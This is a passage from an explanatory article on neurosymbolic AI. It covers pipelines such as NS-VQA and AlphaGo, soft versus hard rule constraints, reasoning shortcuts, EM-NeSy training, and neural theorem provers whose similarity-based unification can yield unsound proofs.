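# Neurosymbolic architectures and the authority of symbolic rules: pipelines, neural theorem provers, logic tensor networks and hard constraints

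## What is a neurosymbolic system, and what would it mean for its rules to be authoritative?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with an explicitly symbolic component. The network learns from examples and can process raw data such as photographs, sound and free text. The symbolic component is a set of rules, a logic program or a solver that derives conclusions from statements people can read. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope of combining the strengths of both. Networks can train on raw data and tolerate faults in it, while symbolic systems offer explanations, provably correct reasoning and a convenient way to include expert knowledge.

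The idea of combining neural networks with logic goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons as a logical calculus, before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. It became a mainstream topic only recently. Saker and colleagues counted the neurosymbolic papers at five leading AI conferences and found one from 2011 to 2015, two from 2016 and 40 from 2017 to 2020.

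Provable correctness is a property of the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system. It extends to the whole system only if the symbolic part controls the output, which it doesn't in many designs.

### What a neural network computes, and how training changes it

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain the machinery with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. The network consists of artificial neurons in layers, and each neuron holds a number, its activation. In the input layer the activations come straight from the picture, for example the grey value of every pixel. Every later neuron computes its activation from the layer before. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. A common choice of curve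 is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

activation = σ(sum of weights × incoming activations + bias)

The last layer has one neuron per possible answer, so a picture yields three numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers are a function of the picture and all the network's weights and biases. Nobody specifies which features the layers in between should detect. Donner and colleagues stress that such networks find patterns in data, and that people afterwards perceive some of those patterns as features.

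Training needs examples with known answers: a picture of a dog with the label (1, 0, 0), a picture of a bear with (0, 1, 0). The weights start out random. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. One simple loss squares the difference for each output, adds the squares, and averages over all examples. Since the outputs depend on the weights and biases, so does the loss, and calculus gives its slope with respect to each of them. The collection of these slopes is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way:

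new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

and repeats this many times, usually on small random batches of examples. Backpropagation is the method that computes all the slopes efficiently. At the end the developers test the network on pictures it has not met before. A perfect score on the training pictures is in fact a bad sign, because a network that fits them too closely does worse on new ones.

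Training can change any rule that designers write into trainable weights, because it adjusts those weights to reduce the loss. Good behaviour on the examples is evidence of good behaviour on future inputs, but does not guarantee it.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A symbolic system works on statements built from predicates, which are symbols for properties or relations that are true or false of things, as in red(light) or parentOf(x, y). A fact applies a predicate to particular things. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then so does this conclusion". The facts and rules together make up a knowledge base.

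Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024), in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, give an example about a burglar alarm. The facts include that there is a burglary, that there is an earthquake, and that Mary hears the alarm. One rule is that a burglary sets off the alarm, another that an earthquake does, and a third that Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it. A solver, a program that derives answers from formal statements by exact rules, can work out whether Mary calls by starting from that question and reasoning backwards. For Mary to call, the alarm must go off and she must hear it. The knowledge base includes the fact that she hears it, and the alarm goes off because there is a burglary, which is also a fact. This chain is a proof that Mary calls, and the earthquake supplies a second one.

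Logicians also describe what follows from a set of premises in terms of truth rather than proof. An interpretation gives every statement a value, true or false. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, use the sentence "happiness is only possible with coffee or a publication". An interpretation satisfies this sentence if happiness and coffee are true and publication is false, but not if only happiness is true. A conclusion follows from premises when it is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true. A solver is sound if it derives only such conclusions. A SAT solver instead searches for any interpretation that satisfies a given formula. In practice, this search can involve millions of variables, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in their CNRS workshop paper, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*.

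Soundness guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true. If a faulty sensor reports a burglary that never happened, the solver will still validly derive that Mary calls.

Logics differ in what they can express. Propositional logic connects whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds variables and quantifiers, so that a single rule, square(x) → rectangle(x), covers every square. Replacing x with a particular thing is called instantiation. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) explains that fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces the usual truth tables with arithmetic. It gives up some properties of classical logic but fits well with gradient-based training. The paper also lists the old complaints that purely symbolic systems are brittle when information is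 incomplete and that their computation becomes unmanageable in complex surroundings.

People can read a rule like the one about squares and change it by editing a line. In a network, the corresponding knowledge is spread over many weights and is hard to find. The two parts therefore have to be connected, usually through the symbols. For example, a network may take in a camera image and output a number for the symbol red(light). A symbol's grounding is its link to the network or data that gives it its value. De Smet and De Raedt, who complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems without an accepted formal definition, propose a definition built on this idea. It takes the possible interpretations that satisfy a logical formula, weights each by the degree of belief that the network supplies, and adds up the results. More than two dozen existing systems fit this definition. It covers how a system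 computes its answers but deliberately leaves open how the system learns, so it does not settle whether training may change the rules.

### Kautz's six types

The best-known classification of neurosymbolic systems comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented it in a lecture at the AAAI conference in 2020. Most surveys now use a version with six types.

1. A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, and all the processing between them is neural. The language model GPT-3, with text going in and text coming out, is a case.
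2. A symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a tree search explores sequences of moves and a network estimates how good the resulting positions are.
3. A network turns raw input into symbols, and a separate symbolic program works on them. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures in this way.
4. Symbolic knowledge goes into the training of a network, which afterwards works alone. The usual example is a network for symbolic mathematics by Guillaume Lample and François Charton.
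5. Designers turn rules into numbers that shape the network through its loss or its weights. Logic tensor networks, which score logical statements by arithmetic and train the network to raise the score, are the standard case.
6. Symbolic reasoning runs inside a neural engine, which starts it when a problem calls for deliberation. Kautz meant this as a goal. Networks that compute the consequences of modal logic programs (logics of necessity and possibility) come near it, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, found no full system of the kind.

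The boundaries between these types are unclear. Saker and colleagues tried to sort their 43 conference papers into the five types from the lecture and found the descriptions "somewhat ambiguous". Two papers fitted two types, and none put symbolic reasoning inside a network. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, describe AlphaGo as a tree search inside a neural network, the reverse of Kautz's reading. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb put Logical Neural Networks, in which each neuron corresponds to one element of a logical formula, in type 4, next to networks that merely train on symbolic examples. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, a set of course slides from Arizona State University, raises the question of whether Logical Neural Networks belong in type 5 instead, and whether type 6 is only a special case of type 3.

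The order of the six types matters more than their labels. Scaraggi and colleagues, who note that several rival classifications now exist, present the types as a scale of rising maturity, with tighter integration further up. Anyone who wants rules to control outputs has reason to read the scale differently. When a separate symbolic program computes the answer, we can identify the rule it used and inspect the derivation. When rules have served only to produce training data or to shape a loss, the finished system may contain nothing but weights, with the rules' contribution mixed into everything else the network learned.

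### A rule for a driving network

A small example makes the difference concrete, and later sections calculate with it. The designers of a self-driving car write one rule:

if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop.

A network processes an image from the car's camera and gives red light 0.6, pedestrian 0.3 and stop 0.5.

The rule forbids only driving on when there is a red light or a pedestrian, so a car that stands still on an empty road obeys it.

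Whether the three numbers break the rule depends on what they mean. The 0.6 could be the probability that the light is red, or it could be a fuzzy truth value, the degree to which "the light is red" is true. Marra and colleagues point out in the CNRS workshop paper that the meaning of such numbers determines how one may combine them. Probabilities of independent events multiply, for instance, but a generic network can learn to combine them in some other way that still produces a plausible-looking number between 0 and 1. Builders of neurosymbolic systems have chosen different interpretations, and so reach different verdicts about the same three outputs.

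### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

Suppose the designers want the network to respect the stop rule. One way is to add a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

error on the task + strength × violation of the rule.

The gradient now pushes the weights towards outputs that fit the rule, but the rule is only a soft constraint. The loss adds the penalty to the task error, so training will produce a network that breaks the rule on some images if doing so reduces the task error by more than it increases the penalty. Even a network that never violates the rule on the training images may violate it on a new street image.

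The other way is to put a small program between the network and the brakes. The program reads each output, and whenever the network reports a red light or a pedestrian but doesn't output "stop", the program substitutes "stop". The system then obeys the rule for every red light or pedestrian the network reports, whatever the network's weights are. If the system is built so that no output can bypass the program, the rule is a hard constraint.

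The workshop paper by Marra and colleagues also draws "a clear distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it". Rewards and loss penalties only encourage compliance, because they allow trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs. Enforcement needs an explicit layer that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects the model's proposed outputs according to a formal specification of what the system must do. Marra and colleagues add that enforcement during use can take far more computation than guidance during training, where an approximate, easily computed signal may be enough.

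Increasing the penalty for breaking a rule can still leave violations possible. In Markov logic networks, an older family of systems, every rule carries a weight, for example 2.0 on the rule that a person smokes if someone who smokes influences them. A higher weight makes situations that violate the rule less probable. As Marra and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, violations become impossible only in the limit, when the weight is infinite.

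Language models have made the same distinction part of everyday engineering. A company can write its rules into the prompt for the model to apply, or it can keep the rules as a running program and use the model for the reading and phrasing that rules cannot do. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen designs of the second kind and holds them all to five principles, including "Rules decide" and "Model text is data". For example, a model might read a contract and propose the name of a signatory, with a supporting quotation. The system stores the proposal as a record, and a rule then accepts it on evidence the program can check, such as whether the quoted words occur in the contract. The system also stores the model's confidence as data, but confidence by itself is not grounds for acceptance.

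### Three conditions for authority

Enforcement is a large part of what people want when they ask that rules govern a system, but a system can enforce rules and still disappoint whoever wrote them. The working definition from here on is that rules are authoritative when three conditions hold together:

1. every output obeys the rules;
2. training cannot change the rules;
3. the symbols in the rules mean what the people who wrote them meant.

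In practice, a rule can have some of these properties without the others. If the stop rule is a penalty in the loss, its wording stays as the designers wrote it throughout training. If people have labelled red lights and pedestrians in the training images, the symbols may well mean what they should. But nothing enforces the rule, so the finished network can still report a red light and drive on.

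A system can also enforce rules that it learned in training. Marra and colleagues describe an architecture, applied among other things to protein design, that learns from data how the parts of a solution constrain one another. When the system is used, it passes the learned constraints to a solver called Toulbar2, which searches for the best solution under them. The search is symbolic, and any combination that a constraint rules out stays out of the answer. But the constraints depend on the data. If a car learned its traffic rules this way from drivers who roll through red lights at night, the solver would apply that habit with complete consistency. Learning the constraints may suit protein design, where nobody knows all the rules in advance, but it is a poor fit for rules that somebody has laid down.

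The condition about meaning is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose a fixed program tells a car to stop if a neural network reports a red light or a pedestrian, and training corrects the network only on whether the car should have stopped. The network can then learn to report a red light whenever it meets a pedestrian. The decision is still correct because either symbol leads to a stop. Every output obeys the rule, and training cannot change the rule. Marra and colleagues take this case from earlier work on what researchers call reasoning shortcuts. The error matters when the learned symbols are reused in an ambulance, which may cross a red light on an emergency call but must still stop for people. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance's rules allow it to drive on.

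They give a starker version with handwritten digits. A network receives three images, and training requires only that its answers for the first two add up to its answer for the third. The network can always satisfy this rule by answering 0 for every image, since 0 + 0 = 0, without being able to recognize any digits.

Rules can be authoritative in this sense and still be bad. If a rule that meets all three conditions is mistaken, the mistake applies to every output, and Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can lower performance or push solutions away from what the data support. Not every task needs authoritative rules, either. Handschuh and colleagues, whose catalogue rests on the principle that rules decide, measured cases in which a language model alone did as well as or better than the combined system.

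## How does a pipeline divide work between a neural network and a symbolic program?

In a pipeline (Kautz's type 3), a neural network produces symbols and a separate program computes every answer from them. Training does not change the program's code, so a pipeline with a hand-written program meets two of the conditions for authority, enforcement and fixed rules, by design. Whether it meets the condition about meaning depends on whether the network produces the right symbols.

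### From a picture to an answer

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a pipeline called NS-VQA that answers questions about pictures. They tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in different colours, sizes and materials. A typical question is how many cubes are behind the sphere. The system works in three stages:

1. Two networks read the picture. One finds the objects and labels each with its shape, size, colour and material, and the other estimates where each object stands. The result is a list of objects that takes up less than 100 bytes.
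2. Another network translates the question into a sequence of instructions.
3. Ordinary Python code runs the instructions on the list, one after another.

For the question about cubes, the sequence would be:

all objects → keep spheres → take the only one → find what is behind it → keep cubes → count

If the list contains three cubes behind the sphere, the answer is 3.

Yi and colleagues trained the picture-reading networks on 4,000 pictures with a label for every object. They trained the question-reading network first on 270 questions paired with the correct instructions, then on questions paired only with their answers. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the CLEVR questions correctly, the best result at the time, compared with 92.6% for people.

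Labelling every object takes a lot of work. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, avoided it with a system that learned words such as "red" and "cube" from pictures, questions and answers alone. It reached 98.9% on CLEVR with less than a tenth of the training pictures, while MAC, a purely neural competitor, dropped to 67.3% when it had only a tenth. They made this possible by having the program work with probabilities. An instruction such as "keep spheres" gives each object a probability of being kept, rather than returning a definite list. The answer then varies smoothly with the network's outputs, so training can work backwards from the answer to the network.

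Recent pipelines have the same structure but use much larger networks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, collects the few facts that matter for a household task, and a symbolic planner works out the steps. The combination completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, both simulated environments.

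### How errors pass downstream

Suppose a program needs three symbols, and the network gets each of them right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

With ten symbols the figure falls to about 0.60.

In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) trained a network to read the handwritten digits of two numbers, which a symbolic component then added. The system got 92.5% of the sums right when the numbers had 4 digits each, 74.9% when they had 15 and 9.2% when they had 100. By the same arithmetic, a network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time would get about 92%, 74% and 13% right. The addition was exact, so the errors came from reading, and a small error rate per digit was enough to make nearly all of the longest sums wrong.

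The program usually cannot detect such errors. If the network labels a cylinder as a cube, the resulting list of objects is as well-formed as a correct one. NS-VQA's code raises an error flag only when an instruction receives the wrong type of input, such as a number in place of a list of objects. The system then picks a random answer of the right type instead of declining to answer. Guessing doesn't lower the score on a test that counts correct answers, but it would be unsuitable for controlling a car's brakes.

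Errors are often not independent, either. The chance that all three symbols above are right can range from 85%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Correlated errors can therefore make all three symbols right more often, on average, than independence would suggest, but the errors also tend to cluster when conditions change.

Yi and colleagues ran into this with a version of CLEVR in which colour and shape are correlated. In one half of the data, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the other half the colours are swapped. NS-VQA, trained on one half, scored 99.8% there and 63.9% on the other. Although every training object had a correct shape label, the network had learned to identify shape by colour, so the symbol "cube" depended on the wrong feature. The fault was easy to find and repair because the parts were separate.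 Yi and colleagues trained a new shape recogniser on pictures without colour and left the rest of the system unchanged, which raised the score on the swapped half to 98.4%.

### A search that calls networks

AlphaGo reverses the arrangement, with a tree search that controls the process and calls neural networks for estimates. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presents the system, which plays a game with far too many possible continuations for a program to try them all.

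Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo's neural networks reduce both the breadth and the depth of its search. A policy network identifies promising moves, so the search tries fewer of them. A value network estimates who is likely to win from a position, so the search can stop well before the end of the game. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0, the first win by a computer over a professional on the full-sized board. Silver and colleagues also report that the networks played about as well without search as the best earlier search programs.

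A network error has milder consequences in AlphaGo than in NS-VQA. The search considers only legal moves, so a bad estimate can lead to a weak move but not an illegal one. The program also stores the exact board position instead of recognising it from a photograph, so its symbols correctly represent the stones and points. The rules of Go are fully authoritative in AlphaGo, but they don't determine which legal move is best. AlphaGo relies on what its networks have learned for that.

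### Training through a program that has no gradient

When every symbol in the training data has a label, developers can train the network separately and connect it to the program afterwards. Often they know only the final answer. Suppose the training data consist of pairs of handwritten digits, and the label for one pair is that the digits add up to 3. To keep the numbers small, let 1 and 2 be the only possible digits, and let the network give these probabilities:

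- left image: 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.4
- right image: 1 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.3

The most probable reading is 1 and 1, which adds up to 2. The network should change, but if the probability of a 2 on the left rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the most probable digit is still 1 and the sum is still 2. The slope is zero, so gradient descent gives no direction for adjusting the network.

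One way around this is trial and error, which NS-VQA's question-reading network used. The system samples an output, runs the program, and makes that output more probable if the answer is right. This method, called REINFORCE, works with any program but learns little when right answers are rare. Seibt and colleagues give the example of a 9 × 9 Sudoku, where a randomly sampled grid is almost never valid.

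Abductive learning instead uses abduction, running the rules backwards to infer which facts would explain an observation. A sum of 3 requires either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, and the network gives the first pair a higher probability (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28) than the second (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). The system corrects the network's reading to 2 and 1, then trains the network as if a person had supplied those labels. If the correction is wrong, the network trains on a wrong label.

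Another family of methods calls the solver several times to construct a substitute for the missing gradient. Marra and colleagues describe two in their workshop paper. I-MLE, short for implicit maximum likelihood estimation, randomly perturbs the solver's input scores, finds the highest-scoring solution each time, and uses the differences between solutions as a learning signal. Black-box differentiation also makes extra solver calls and derives an artificial gradient from them. Neither method needs access to the solver's inner workings, but the extra calls add computation to every training step.

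EM-NeSy, the method of Seibt and colleagues, keeps all the explanations that fit the answer and weights them by probability. It adapts expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure from 1977 for models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variables are the symbols z, the input is x, and the known answer is y. The expectation step computes how probable each set of symbols is once the answer is known:

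posterior(z) = p_network(z | x) × p_program(y | z) / p(y | x)

In the example, p_program is 1 for pairs that add up to 3 and 0 for the others. The two surviving pairs have probabilities 0.28 and 0.18, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by this total gives 0.61 for "2 and 1" and 0.39 for "1 and 2". The maximisation step treats these numbers as fixed targets and trains the network towards them by lowering

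loss = −Σ posterior(z) × log p_network(z | x)

The probability of a 2 on the left should therefore move from 0.4 towards 0.61. Gradients pass only through the network, so the expectation step can use any inference program that supplies the posterior.

Seibt and colleagues prove that if the posterior is exact, the loss that uses it has the same gradient as the usual loss, −log p(y | x), which DeepProbLog and related systems lower by differentiating through the probability calculation. The probability p(y | x) is a sum over all sets of symbols, and the gradient of the logarithm of a sum is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual terms' logarithms. The weights in this average are the posterior probabilities of the sets of symbols.

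On sums of 100-digit numbers, EM-NeSy trained in 8.5 minutes and used at most 35.5 GB of memory, while differentiating through the same inference procedure took 36 minutes and up to 90.6 GB. Any difference in accuracy was within the large variation between runs.

A poor approximation of the posterior can ruin training, though. A variant that kept only the best explanation averaged 33% on 4-digit sums, compared with 92.5% for the full method. On 9 × 9 Sudoku grids, one approximate method failed completely, and another reached 53.3% in eight minutes. On the largest path-finding maps, EM-NeSy averaged 69.6% but varied enormously between runs. I-MLE consistently reached about 93.4% on these maps but took almost four hours, compared with eight minutes for EM-NeSy.

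These methods can all leave the program's rules unchanged. They do not rule out reasoning shortcuts, because they reward any reading that explains the answer.

### A robot that plans with symbols

The division of labour also applies to physical tasks. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a Tufts University study, compared two kinds of robot controller on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A simulated arm has to move a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

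In the neurosymbolic controller, a classical planner computes the sequence of moves, a vision network locates the blocks, and small learned skills carry out each move. Duggan and colleagues compared this controller with π0, an openly available vision-language-action model. Such a model is a single large network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They fine-tuned two versions of π0. One received only the command to play Towers of Hanoi, and the other received the steps of an optimal plan, one at a time.

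| | Planner with learned skills | π0, single command | π0, given optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, success | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, success | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | about 40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

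π0 trained on 300 recorded episodes that included complete three-block games. The neurosymbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a complete game. Neither had seen four blocks in play.

Much of the gap between the two systems on the three-block game seems to come from more reliable movements rather than from the planner. The game takes seven moves. A controller that succeeds at each move 87% of the time, independently, would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the neurosymbolic system, which scored 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to imprecise execution, and giving it an optimal plan did not solve the problem. They suspect that the version given a single command had partly memorised the three-block game.

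The planner's contribution is clearer with four blocks. It computed a new, longer plan from the same description of the moves, whereas both versions of π0 tended to start playing the three-block game. π0 carried the top block towards the right-hand platform even when the instruction named the middle one.

However, a solver inferred the planner's rules from the demonstrations, with the help of human labels. Different demonstrations could have produced different rules, so the rules were not authoritative in the sense used here. The planner also controls only the plan, and a learned skill can still drop a block in the wrong place.

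The study covers one puzzle in simulation and one robot model from 2024. Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for plans, of which 84% were optimal and the rest invalid. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show how the strongest would perform. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that general-purpose models completed the Tower of Hanoi over multiple trials when they worked with a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects and their relations. Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrid systems, welcomes the Tufts result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, but points out that the winning system was purpose-built rather than general.

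Symbolic structure has helped on a physical robot too. *NS-VLA* (2026) turns an instruction into a sequence of basic steps and gives a vision-language-action model the current step. Success on ten tasks with a real arm rose from 40% to 60%. The plan guides the network but does not check the movements it outputs.

### Choosing between a solver and a language model

Some systems have to decide whether to send a question to a symbolic program. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to exact solvers and leaves word problems to a small language model. The router reduces a question to a sequence of word types, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Small automata then accept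 or reject the sequence for each category. The system learned these automata from examples and from the language model's classifications.

On 100 test questions, each asked three times, the system answered 98.3% correctly. The same language model scored 58.7% when it had to choose and call the solvers itself. Part of the gap comes from giving the routed model up to 512 tokens (word fragments) to reason through each word problem. With a limit of 30 tokens, the routed system scored 78%, and this was the only setting at which it used less energy than the model calling its own tools. Routing clearly helped on the structured questions. The routed system answered all of them correctly, while the model calling its own tools scored 95% in arithmetic, 76% in algebra and 59% in logic, where it often failed to call the solver.

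On this test, the learned router was no more accurate than hand-written routing rules, which reached 99.0%. The four categories were also easy to tell apart. An exact solver only helps with questions it was built to answer, and when the router was trained with another method, it sent 9 of the 25 word problems to the wrong place.

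## How do neural theorem provers work, and are their proofs still proofs?

The pipelines described above use an exact solver, which gradients cannot pass through, so training has to work around it. A neural theorem prover instead makes the solver itself differentiable. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced this design by modifying the proof procedure of Prolog, a logic programming language. The main change was to the test of whether two symbols are the same. This change lets the prover learn from data and complete proofs in which the symbols don't quite match, but it also means the prover can derive false conclusions from true premises.

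### Backward chaining in Prolog

Suppose a knowledge base about the Simpson family contains two facts and one rule:

- fatherOf(abe, homer)
- parentOf(homer, bart)
- if fatherOf(x, z) and parentOf(z, y), then grandfatherOf(x, y)

To find out whether Abe is Bart's grandfather, Prolog works backwards from that goal, like the solver in the burglar alarm example:

1. The goal is grandfatherOf(abe, bart). No fact matches it, but the conclusion of the rule does if x is Abe and y is Bart.
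2. The rule's conditions become the new goals, fatherOf(abe, z) and parentOf(z, bart).
3. The goal fatherOf(abe, z) matches a fact if z is Homer.
4. The remaining goal is now parentOf(homer, bart), which is a fact. No goals are left, so the proof is complete.

The matching in these steps is called unification. Prolog compares two statements position by position. A variable takes the value of whatever is in the same position in the other statement, while two predicates or two names must be identical, or that branch of the search fails. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (Rocktäschel, 2017) describes the search as two functions that call each other. OR tries a goal against every fact and every rule, and only one attempt has to succeed. AND goes through the conditions of a rule, which must all succeed.

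Strict matching makes the derivations sound and ends most branches early. It also makes Prolog rigid. The query grandpaOf(abe, bart) fails unless the knowledge base has a rule that connects "grandpa" with "grandfather".

### Similarity in place of equality

A neural theorem prover assigns a vector, which is a list of trainable numbers, to every predicate and every name. Where Prolog asks whether two symbols are identical, the prover computes how close their vectors are:

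similarity(a, b) = exp(−distance(a, b) / 2μ²)

Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, so 2μ² is 1 and the formula becomes exp(−distance). Identical vectors have similarity 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows, but never reaches it.

Three modules build the proofs. Each receives and returns proof states, which consist of the variable values assigned so far and a score that starts at 1.

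- *Unify* compares two statements. It gives variables their values exactly as Prolog does. For every other pair of symbols it computes the similarity, and the new score is the minimum of the old score and these similarities.
- *Or* unifies a goal with every fact and every rule's conclusion, then passes each rule's conditions to *and*.
- *And* fills in the known variables in each condition and calls *or* to prove it, with one level less of permitted depth. When no depth is left, the branch fails. The published experiments used a depth of 2.

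The prover's answer is the highest score among the proofs it completes. The modules together form one large network, and gradients can flow from the answer back to the vectors.

For an example, let the knowledge base contain dadOf(abe, homer) instead of fatherOf(abe, homer), and let the query be grandpaOf(abe, bart). The proof through the grandfather rule needs two inexact matches:

- grandpaOf with grandfatherOf, at distance 0.2: exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82
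- dadOf with fatherOf, at distance 0.5: exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

All other matches are exact, so the proof scores min(1, 0.82, 0.61) = 0.61. A competing proof matches the query directly with the fact parentOf(homer, bart), which requires matching Abe to Homer. If their vectors lie 1.5 apart, this proof scores at most 0.22. The prover returns the proof with the highest score, which is the one that uses the rule.

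Taking the minimum reflects the idea that a proof succeeds only if every step does. Multiplying the similarities would also express this, but Rocktäschel expected it to make training unstable for longer proofs. But with the minimum, a proof with ten matches at distance 0.2 scores 0.82, the same as a proof with one such match, whereas the product would be exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The score therefore does not reflect the accumulation of small errors that ruined the long sums in the pipeline experiments, and it should not be read as the probability that the conclusion is true.

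### A proof that Abe is a grandmother

In the original facts, Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent. The predicate grandmotherOf could plausibly lie at distance 0.1 from grandfatherOf, because both relate people two generations apart. The query grandmotherOf(abe, bart) would then match the conclusion of the grandfather rule with similarity exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90, and both of the rule's conditions would match facts exactly. The prover would therefore conclude with a score of 0.90 that Abe is Bart's grandmother, although every fact and the rule are true.

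Much of this derivation is still symbolic. The variable z stands for Homer in both conditions, and the rule requires a father and then a parent. But soundness also requires the same predicate throughout, and the prover accepts a different one if its vector is close enough. Since similarity is never exactly 0, unification fails only when two statements have different numbers of arguments or when the prover would apply the same rule twice. Any two-place statement therefore receives a positive score if the knowledge base contains even one two-place fact.

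Wu and Li (2022), in *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN*, end a branch when the similarity falls below a set minimum. This saves computation but does not solve the problem. In the example, a minimum of 0.85 would reject the true match between "grandpa" and "grandfather" and accept the false one between "grandmother" and "grandfather".

Training may push the two predicates apart. For every known fact, Rocktäschel and Riedel generate presumably false statements by replacing one or both names at random. The loss is −log(score) for a known fact and −log(1 − score) for a generated statement. If the system generates grandmotherOf(abe, bart), the score of 0.90 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and the gradient moves grandmotherOf away from grandfatherOf. But training can correct only the confusions that appear in its samples, and a generated statement may be true, since the knowledge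 base doesn't contain every true statement.

Similarity also cannot represent the many rules that hold in only one direction, because the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. For example, everyone who has a brother has a sibling, but some people with siblings have no brother. A rule can express this one-way relation, but if the prover learns it by moving the vectors for "brother" and "sibling" together, it will infer brothers from siblings just as readily as siblings from brothers.

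Even when the conclusion is right, the proof may not explain why. Marra and colleagues show in their survey how a neural theorem prover can derive child(bob, an) from the fact mother(an, bob). One derivation matches "child" with "mother" and Bob with An based on their similarity, which does not explain why Bob is An's child.

A proof checker, such as the one in DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, would reject all these steps. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) likewise objects to differentiable logic in general, on the grounds that approximating logical operations introduces noise and loses the guarantee of exact conclusions. A neural theorem prover's output is better described as an argument by analogy in the form of a proof.

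That can be an advantage for the task Rocktäschel and Riedel had in mind, which was filling gaps in large collections of facts. Freebase, one such collection, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. A sound prover can add only what already follows from the facts and rules. A missing birthplace usually doesn't, so it has to be guessed, and a guess is easier to check if it comes with a visible derivation than if it comes with only a number.

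The grandfather rule is not authoritative in this system, even if a person wrote it and its wording never changes, because training moves the vector of grandfatherOf, which changes the queries the rule applies to. The rule also cannot prohibit anything, since rules of this kind only derive positive conclusions. The prover takes the maximum score over all proofs, so adding a rule can raise a statement's score but never lower it.

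### Learning rules from templates

The prover can also learn rules that nobody has written. The user supplies a template that fixes the number of conditions and the way they share variables:

if #2(x, z) and #3(z, y), then #1(x, y)

Each numbered slot has its own trainable vector instead of a known predicate. During training, the system hides a known fact and tries to prove it from the rest of the knowledge base. If the best proof uses the template, the gradient moves the slot vectors so that such proofs score higher. After training, the system decodes the rule by replacing each slot with the known predicate whose vector is nearest. For example, slot 1 might become grandparentOf, and slots 2 and 3 might become parentOf.

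The system gives each decoded rule a confidence. It computes the similarity between each slot's vector and that of the nearest predicate, and takes the lowest similarity as the confidence. A proof that uses the rule cannot score higher than this. The confidence therefore measures how faithfully the readable rule describes the learned vectors, not how often the rule is true.

*Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) lists rules learned from WordNet, a database of word meanings, that illustrate the difference. One sensible rule, with confidence 0.995, is that if x is a member of y, then y has x as a member. A less sensible one, with confidence 0.998, is that if y is similar to x, then x has y as a part.

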